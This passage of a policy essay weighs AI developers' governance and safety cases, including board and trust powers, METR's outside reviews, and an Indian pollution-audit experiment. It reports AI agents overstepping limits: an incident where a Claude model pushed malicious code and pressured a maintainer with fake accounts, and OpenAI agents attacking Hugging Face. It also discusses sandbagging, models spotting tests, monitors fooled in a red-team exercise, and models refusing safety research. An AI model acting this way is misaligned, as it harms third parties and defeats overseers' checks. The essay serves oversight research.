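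Companies may respond to the register by promising less. Karnofsky already worries that people treat any revision of a safety policy as dishonourable, which discourages companies from fixing rules that don't work. Marking openly withdrawn promises separately from broken ones would help, as long as the register also shows how close each promise was to requiring a sacrifice from the company. The register should also list what each developer has declined to promise. Otherwise Mistral, which has no published safety framework, would have a cleaner record than Anthropic.

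## Whether ownership and control can hold a company to its claim

Even a complete record of kept promises would only describe the people who kept them, and other people may be in charge when transformative AI arrives. Any of Anthropic's seven founders could retire or fall ill, or they could quarrel, as OpenAI's founders did. Whoever is in charge may also face pressure from investors and suppliers who have paid for data centres and want their money back. Governments can overrule a company too, as when the US president uses the Defense Production Act to make American firms put defence orders first. So even someone who completely trusts Dario Amodei or Sam Altman needs to know what would bind him if he changed his mind, and what would bind his successors.

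A company's charter, share classes and contracts can do some of this, though they can't do much against a determined government. A reviewer would put the same questions to any company:

- Who can stop a release?
- Who can replace the leaders?
- Who can change the rules?
- Who sees the information needed to use these powers?
- Who can go to court?

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October filing for its share sale, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The filing divides power among five classes of stock.

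| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
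| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in Anthropic. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust has had the power to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, although one of those seats has an additional approval requirement. The founders' 50.1% is enough to elect the other three. According to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

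A company's board normally hires and fires its chief executive, so the trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei, though they would probably all have to agree because the founders choose the other three. On 7 October one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May, as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* on LessWrong. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei and the two other directors whom the trust had not elected could outvote the trust's three. He could not break a tie if he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal.

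The trustees choose fellow trustees by majority vote for renewable one-year terms, but must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic could put her there because Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from its usual independence rule. The notice gives management a chance to argue against a candidate, but no power to veto one.

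The founders' extra votes are new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic wanted them to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but they keep the votes even after doing so. Their control ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. If a majority of the remaining founders can't agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. Four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote today, and if four of the seven left, any two of the other three could do so.

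Once the founders' share is gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. He reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust until then.

This makes the power to change the rules the hardest part of the structure to judge. The trust's share has no expiry date. Before the offering, the charter allowed that share to become ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several share classes. From this, loops inferred that any way of dissolving the trust against its will had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the new structure as very difficult to change because several parties have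 to agree. A reviewer would want the exact thresholds. If the founders needed the support of nine in ten employees, the trust would be fairly secure, but a bare majority might be easy to find in a company whose staff own a lot of its stock.

The amendment route also has a legitimate purpose. Trustees who pick their own successors could become foolish or lazy, and someone would then need the power to remove them.

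The share sale has made it easier to sue Anthropic's directors. Delaware law lets shareholders who own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's stock sue its directors for failing to balance the three interests. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2% of the stock. At the $965 billion valuation from earlier in 2026, 2% was worth more than $19 billion. At the offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares are now enough. People who own no shares can't bring such a case, even if a model endangers them. Judges also defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it, so a lawsuit would rarely stop a release.

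### Investors without votes

Amazon and Google own about 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, by Zinner's account of the final prospectus, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. Their influence comes through contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Other suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that these rights don't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

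Still, a company with bills this large will find it hard to withhold a product for long. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months from the end of September, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. The share sale raised about $117 billion, so the company could probably afford to hold back one model for some months. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, because the company could run out of money whatever class of shares its founders hold.

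### OpenAI and the failed dismissal of 2023

Since October 2025 OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had found nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to its board on such a decision.

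The two OpenAI boards share many members, which weakens the foundation's independence. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, thinks the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but says of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

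OpenAI's previous structure also gave control to a non-profit board, which dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and investors pressed for his return. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. People still dispute why the board dismissed him. Fortune cites reports that safety concerns played a part, whereas an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust.

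The episode is therefore a good test of whether a board can hold to a decision that staff and investors oppose, though a poor one of whether it can stop a dangerous model. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court reversed them. They lost because an AI company is worth very little without its researchers. They had also given employees almost no reason to set aside their loyalty to Altman. A board that published its evidence and had a respected successor ready might have won.

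OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but it gave way after most of the staff threatened to leave. The 2025 agreement mostly strengthens the foundation's legal rights, so it does little to address that threat. Anthropic could face the same problem, since its staff could find work at any rival within days.

Fortune also compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company whose independent board could act against the interests of its owner, Unilever. A critic quoted in the article called it "an ill-considered arrangement", because the directors could do great damage and were hard to remove. Investors would probably raise the same objection to a safety board that nobody can overrule, and the objection has some merit.

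### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, and no trust or foundation sits above it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so they can elect the whole board. The board chooses Alphabet's chief executive, who can overrule or replace Demis Hassabis. DeepMind has internal safety councils, but they answer to the same management. DeepMind spent years seeking more independence from Google, which ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported.

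Alphabet has a very profitable advertising business, so it can afford to delay a model more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI. Page and Brin could insist on caution, but no outside body has the right to. Shareholders who sued would have to argue that a release harmed Alphabet, rather than the public.

### A release that the safety staff oppose

Suppose a company has trained a model that appears to deceive its testers. A rival has just released a comparable model, and management wants to follow in two weeks. The safety staff think the model needs three more months.

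At Anthropic they would first take their objection to the executives. If that failed, they could try the board's safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both elected by the trust. The trust itself has to approve the risk report only when the case for release leans heavily on comparison with rivals. This gives management a reason to argue instead that the risk is low in absolute terms, even when the comparison is the more honest argument.

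The trustees can't order a halt directly. According to the share filing, they have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but outside the cases that need its approval, it would have to work through its directors. All four directors would have to vote against the release. If one sided with management, the trust could replace that director, but finding someone suitable might take longer than two weeks. The trust also had only four trustees when Anthropic filed its prospectus, so they could split evenly. If the trust did win, the founders might ask the employees to help them overrule it.

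OpenAI's route is shorter. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. If either of them approves the release over the group's objection, the Safety and Security Committee can halt it without dismissing anybody. But the committee has to learn of the dispute in time, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made employees more hesitant to take a disagreement outside their own management.

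If Altman ignored the committee, the foundation could replace the company's directors, and the new ones could dismiss him. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be judging a decision they had already accepted there. California's attorney general could also go to court to enforce the agreement. After that, the outcome would again depend on whether the staff stayed.

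OpenAI's structure is better for stopping a single release, while Anthropic's keeps its overseers further from the business. At both companies, a release usually goes ahead unless somebody intervenes in time, which gives management the advantage. A stronger rule would forbid any major release until a named independent body had seen the safety staff's objections and signed off. Developers have promised the White House independent board committees, which could take on this job if they get the power to refuse a release.

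### Whether the trust is weak or captured

An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust has since gained its board majority, and the largest outside investors hold stock without general voting rights. That answers much of the worry about investors, but the founders and employees also own stock.

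Other critics doubt that the trustees are the right people. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who drafted the arrangement described the trust as a group of experts in AI and ethics. The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They are distinguished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic's founders also helped select the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that their involvement could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

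A defender could answer that the trustees' main task is to choose directors, and Bernanke has more experience making unpopular decisions under pressure than most alignment researchers. I find that fairly persuasive for ordinary disputes. In the hypothetical release, though, the trustees would have to decide whether a model is deceiving its testers, and they would depend on management or the safety staff to explain the evidence.

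In November 2025, Mikhail Samin made the broadest case that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. Samin reported that Anthropic had left two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, believing that it was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it said pushed the frontier. Some employees said that not pushing the frontier had been the strategy for a while but never a formal commitment.

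If a private assurance can mean so little, the formal structure has to do more to hold a company to its claim. Samin argued that Anthropic's structure couldn't do this. In Samin's view, the trust was too far from operating decisions, and an unpublished agreement with investors might prevent Anthropic's directors from dismissing the chief executive. Samin found no evidence that one director, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, had shown notable concern about extinction risk. Investors could also influence the company without votes, because it would need more money from them. Samin urged staff who work on capabilities to press for stronger governance or consider stopping that work.

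The sharpest reply came from a commenter who disclosed that about two-thirds of their net worth was in OpenAI shares. The commenter agreed that Anthropic had done various shady things, but thought Samin had written to lower trust in the company rather than to understand it. They argued that calling a company untrustworthy means little without a stated standard or a comparison with other AI companies, and that leaders sometimes have good reasons to change their minds. They also found it hard to separate what Samin knew from what Samin had inferred. To show that Anthropic is as focused on commercial success as OpenAI, for instance, a critic would need to know how each company divides its staff, computing power and executives' time.

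Samin asked for specific errors to correct and said that a blunt conclusion can still be accurate. Another participant thought motives didn't matter, because Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them, which is a reason to doubt its next commitment.

The complaint about the word "untrustworthy" is fair, but a narrower version of Samin's argument still holds. Outsiders shouldn't rely on an assurance from Anthropic's leaders unless something in the written structure would hold them to it. Some of that structure has improved since Samin wrote. The trust has its majority, and by October 2026 the charter no longer gave the investors' director special approval rights over matters listed in a secret agreement. Investors also no longer have a board seat of their own to fill. The general vote now fills that seat, and the founders will control that vote until at least five of the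 seven have left.

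## Technical safety arguments and what outside reviewers found

Directors who can stop a release still need to know whether the model is dangerous. They learn this largely from documents by the company's own staff, so their ability to judge the danger depends heavily on how well the staff argue their case and whether anyone outside the company has tested the argument.

### How a safety case works

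A safety case starts from a top-level claim about one system in one use. The author divides that claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions that would invalidate the whole argument if they were false. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. Unlike with a list of test results, a reader can see what each result is supposed to prove and look for steps that don't follow.

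Take the claim that a model will not sabotage its developer's work. Anthropic worries about this because models used inside AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained, as well as the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. A simplified case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't sabotage work without someone noticing | Tests of its ability to evade oversight | Anyone can test a released model, but only the company can give access to unreleased ones |
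| It has no hidden tendency to try | Its behaviour in simulated work, and the history of its training | Outsiders can run simulations, but the training history rests on the company's word |
| Monitoring and code review would catch an attempt | Logs, and staged attacks on the monitors | Almost nothing without access to the company's systems |
| The author has thought of all the serious ways to sabotage work | A search by experts for missing ones | All of it, if the company publishes its list |
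| The company runs the model with the safeguards it describes | Internal records | Nothing without access to the records |

Outsiders have tested parts of the technical safety argument. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that testing for a harmful tendency is much harder than testing for an ability, because the tester has to find out what the model will do when given the chance. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for models sabotaging safety research and confirmed no cases, although some models frequently refused to do the work. Refusals also slow safety research, but they are less dangerous than a hidden flaw because staff can see them.

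Testing the monitoring claim required inside access. A researcher from METR, a non-profit evaluation group, spent three weeks at Anthropic in 2026 attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its AI agents. According to METR (2026), the researcher played the role of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if Anthropic had also been monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, it would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to beat the monitors. That conclusion depends on models continuing to plan in a form people can read, and on Anthropic continuing to read it.

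Some invented numbers show how much one bad assumption can do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has a hidden tendency to sabotage, a 10% chance that it could hide an attempt from the people it works with, and a 20% chance that the remaining safeguards would then fail. The chance of successful sabotage is:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.1%

If the model did badly on the ability tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the real chance that it could hide an attempt might be 80%. A model that good at hiding would also be better at getting past the other safeguards, so their chance of failing might be 60%. A single mistake in the safety case would then raise the result to 2.4%, or 24 times the first estimate.

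Passing a behaviour test can be weak evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model could recognise the test. Suppose a reviewer initially sees a 5% chance that a model is inclined to sabotage, and a harmless model would pass the test 95% of the time. If a model inclined to sabotage would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If it can recognise the test and would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 4.7%. The reviewer therefore needs to know how often the test catches a dangerous model. Researchers can estimate this by training some models to misbehave and seeing how many the test catches, though planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise by themselves.

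Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much more elaborate case, with eight main claims about misalignment. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unknown misalignment across their behaviour in general. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to be adversarial, the training these models received, and its alignment assessment. It judges that each argument alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely".

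Four moderately strong arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that was good at hiding its goals could pass the alignment assessment, and if earlier models had also hidden theirs, experience with them would be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic seems aware of this danger, since it lists as limitations that its models may be better at evading oversight than it believes and may recognise tests more often.

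### What a risk report adds

A risk report covers more than a safety case for one model does. Anthropic's reports have to cover every model it has released and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already reported on. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, and which safeguards differed from their descriptions in the previous report.

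Looking back in this way has produced some of the most useful disclosures. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the gap, so Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it. During those eleven months, though, anyone at the company who cited the filters in a safety argument was unknowingly relying on something that didn't fully work.

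In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models now do so well on its best tests that the scores no longer show the limits of the models' abilities.

Williams and Freund think that risk reports make Anthropic more transparent but still depend largely on what it chooses to disclose. The company's main internal check is to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, any of whom could object if the public version was misleading. This deters crude deception but does little to catch mistakes that everyone at the company shares.

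The reports also go out of date. The August report describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. The report also covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which the public can't test. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic may have built it for specialised internal work or may consider it too capable or dangerous to release.

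### When Anthropic has to let a reviewer in

Under version 3 of the RSP, Anthropic must commission an outside review of a risk report when two conditions are both met. First, the report covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed its threshold for automated research. This means either that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. Second, the public version of the report leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully decide whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of carrying out the policy), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets the second condition. The trust can also request a review in any other case.

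These conditions leave large gaps. If a model was unusually deceptive but couldn't yet automate research, Anthropic would not have to commission a review unless the trust asked for one. Nor would it have to if the model could automate research but the public report was nearly complete, presumably because outsiders could then judge the report for themselves. But they could judge only the report's argument and would still have to accept its facts without checking them.

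Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting the board and with the trust's approval. The reviewer receives the report within a week after the board and the trust do, redacted only where the law or the company's legal rights require it, and has 30 days to comment. The company may already have acted by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust look at a report, and may require this later.

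The public sees less than the reviewer because Anthropic can redact trade secrets, private information, anything that could help someone cause harm, and material it must protect by law. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. The reviewer then publishes a written assessment of the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. The reviewer may criticise Anthropic's conduct during the review but may not reveal confidential information.

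According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not asked for a review of the August report. He would at minimum request one next time. METR reviewed parts of it anyway, at first on terms that gave Anthropic more control than the RSP would have.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In a 2025 trial report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with that assessment in its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had given METR the unredacted draft and internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. For METR's review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. In that review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly,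 but thought it could have done more analysis in some places.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, was much more critical. The reviewers wrote that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. They accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, some of which Anthropic had not made public. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review that took them into account but kept the criticism.

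In the autumn, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) similarly examined the August case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. The review was fairly lightweight, because the three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

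A reviewer can reasonably accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. In the worked example, someone might think the 5% estimate was poorly supported and still agree that the risk was low, because the model was plainly not good enough at hiding what it did. But Anthropic will presumably use much the same method for its next model, which may be better at hiding things. METR's criticism is therefore more relevant to later models, even though its agreement is reassuring about the ones it considered.

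On 15 October, shortly before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and in early talks with Hugging Face.

METR soon took a second look at automated research with much greater access, including the private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive other non-public data from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

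The disagreement is serious even though both sides rated the danger as low. METR published its doubts 16 weeks after the date the report describes, and an early warning becomes less useful the later it comes. If the two organisations disagreed in the same way about the main threshold for automated research, Anthropic would decide for itself whether it had to commission an outside review.

The published evidence can't settle who is right. On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still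 very uncertain about it.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which fits its long-standing policy on publishing research. But the redacted evidence is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own work, and critics need to know that to judge whether the company adds more risk than it removes. For now they have to rely on METR's account of the evidence, which is better than relying on Anthropic's.

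### Reviews of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR has examined OpenAI too, though mostly in narrower ways. In October 2025 METR published a summary of its review of the methodology for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. METR later evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Such an evaluation can show what a model does in tests, but it doesn't cover the company's whole argument for releasing the model. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

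The closest thing to a comparison is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could escape the companies' control. One reviewer examining four companies over the same month comes much closer to a fair comparison than four companies each describing themselves. However, the study covered only one kind of danger, and its check on Google was narrower than the review Anthropic's full risk reports have received.

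METR said that, apart from exceptions it marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That is very different from the redactions at Anthropic in the autumn. Part of the reason may be that a reviewer with deeper access sees more secrets, and so has more that it can't publish. A company could therefore give METR deeper access and still leave the public with less evidence to read.

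METR has published more criticism of Anthropic's reports than of Google's, but this doesn't mean Anthropic's models are more dangerous. METR could criticise Anthropic's argument because Anthropic had written it down and shared it. When a developer hasn't done this, outsiders have to rely more on its word that a model is safe, regardless of how safe the model is.

### The July 2026 test and its two accounts

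On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Instead, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

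Each organisation had reason to blame the other, since the institute ran the test and Anthropic built the model. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected and turned off the filters against hacking. It also conceded that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the model towards more extreme methods. According to Cyber Daily, the testers had wrongly assumed that a model with alignment training didn't need to be told not to manipulate people. Even so, the institute said the agent showed signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and went further than the institute had expected.

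Anthropic described the incident more severely over time. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said only that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described this incident and the company's own earlier ones as an operational security failure plus two alignment problems. On 23 October, the same day as the institute's investigation, Anthropic published a full assessment and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

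The two October accounts agree on the conditions of the test, and neither treats the faulty setup as a complete explanation. They differ mainly in how they investigated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) analysed records of the model's actions and found unsanctioned ones affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs. It examined one of the nine in depth before turning to the other eight. The institute replayed altered versions of the scenario to find out what made the model attack.

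The replays matter because the agent may have thought everyone involved was fictional, in which case it wasn't really deceiving anyone. In August, UK AISI wasn't sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. For the October investigation, it told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So the model seems to have known that the action was wrong and done it anyway, which is more worrying than dishonesty in the original runs.

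A sceptic could fairly object that a model in a replayed test might not believe what the testers tell it about the target. The results for newer Claude models are hard to interpret for a related reason. These models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested.

The incident weakens the part of a safety case that relies on the model's good character. The test happened less than two weeks after the date Anthropic's August report describes, and Mythos 5 was one of the main models in that report. An honest author would now rely less on how the model tends to behave and more on monitoring and on limits to what it can do. The incident doesn't refute METR's view that the risk was low, because Anthropic's August argument was about catastrophic sabotage and the institute had removed safeguards that normally protect the public.

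Each organisation was investigating an event it had helped to cause. Anthropic made a better arrangement for the three incidents it had reported on 30 July, in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation but a misconfigured test connected it to the internet. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate, initially for eight weeks. METR could see records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who had permission to share confidential information.

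### From one safe model to a trustworthy developer

Even if METR had accepted every step of Anthropic's August argument, that would have been good evidence only about particular models in the summer of 2026. The stewardship claim is about systems that nobody has built yet and how the company will behave when it builds them.

Safety arguments based on what a model can't do stop working as models improve. Anthropic accepts that early safety cases may lean heavily on such arguments, and METR's reassurance about the monitors was explicitly about current models. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends treating much of the evidence as suspect, because AI systems may by then be doing a lot of the analysis behind the safety case and may be good at deceiving people. The company has already taken a small step toward having AI do this analysis by including Claude's review of the misalignment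 assessment in the August report. The review may have caught some errors, but Claude is also the model family being assessed.

Small risks also add up over many models. If each new model carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and the risks are independent, twenty models carry a combined risk of about 9.5%. A reviewer who accepted all twenty safety cases because each risk was low would have accepted a combined risk that hardly anyone would call low. Anthropic and its rivals would need to include this running total in their overall assessments.

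It is hard to learn from a successful safety case what the company would do if one failed. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it, though some cases also need approval from the board and the trust. They would face the most pressure to accept a weak argument when a rival was about to release something better. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic to join METR, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

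Benton also warns that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Outside reviews make that less likely, but they haven't yet shown how Anthropic would respond to a very bad finding. In its published reports, Anthropic has rated the risks of sabotage and automated research as low or very low. If a safety case failed shortly before a profitable release, and outsiders could confirm that Anthropic then delayed the release, that would be better evidence of its stewardship than another case that passed.

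## What makes a reviewer independent

An outsider would have to be willing to annoy a company to confirm that it had really delayed a profitable release. Much of what the public knows about the safety arguments of Anthropic and OpenAI comes from METR, which has access to both companies by invitation. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports, so an invited reviewer can disagree with its host, but the host can withdraw the invitation.

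Independence has at least five parts:

- who chooses the reviewer
- who pays
- who sets the questions
- who controls publication
- what the reviewer stands to lose by giving an unwelcome answer

A reviewer can have some of these and lack others. A company that chooses its reviewer can pick a lenient one, and one that pays its reviewer can stop. If the company sets the questions, even an honest reviewer may spend months on the safest part of the business. If it controls publication, it can withhold the findings. METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude had this last weakness. The group explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or responsibility to reveal what it found, and that nobody should consider it to have audited either model.

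A reviewer can stand to lose much more than a fee. An evaluation group that loses access to a company's models may have nothing left to evaluate. Its staff may own shares in the company, have close friends there or hope to work there. The group may depend on a donor who got rich from the company's stock. These ties can bias a judgement without anyone lying, because people readily believe that their friends are competent and that a borderline result is a pass.

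### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on the effects of changing these arrangements comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly report by a certified auditor, whom the plant hires and pays. The rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant. At that price, many auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

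*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules. To find out how much the plants really polluted, teams from engineering colleges visited them unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same points.

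| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew about | 20% of readings, chosen at random |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
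| Reported soot and dust levels just below the limit | 73% | 39% |

Auditors working under the usual rules falsified their reports cautiously. They put 73% of soot and dust readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where a reading looks legal but not suspiciously clean. The colleges found only 19% in that range. The auditors reported 7% of these readings as over the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were.

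The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules than at the others, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

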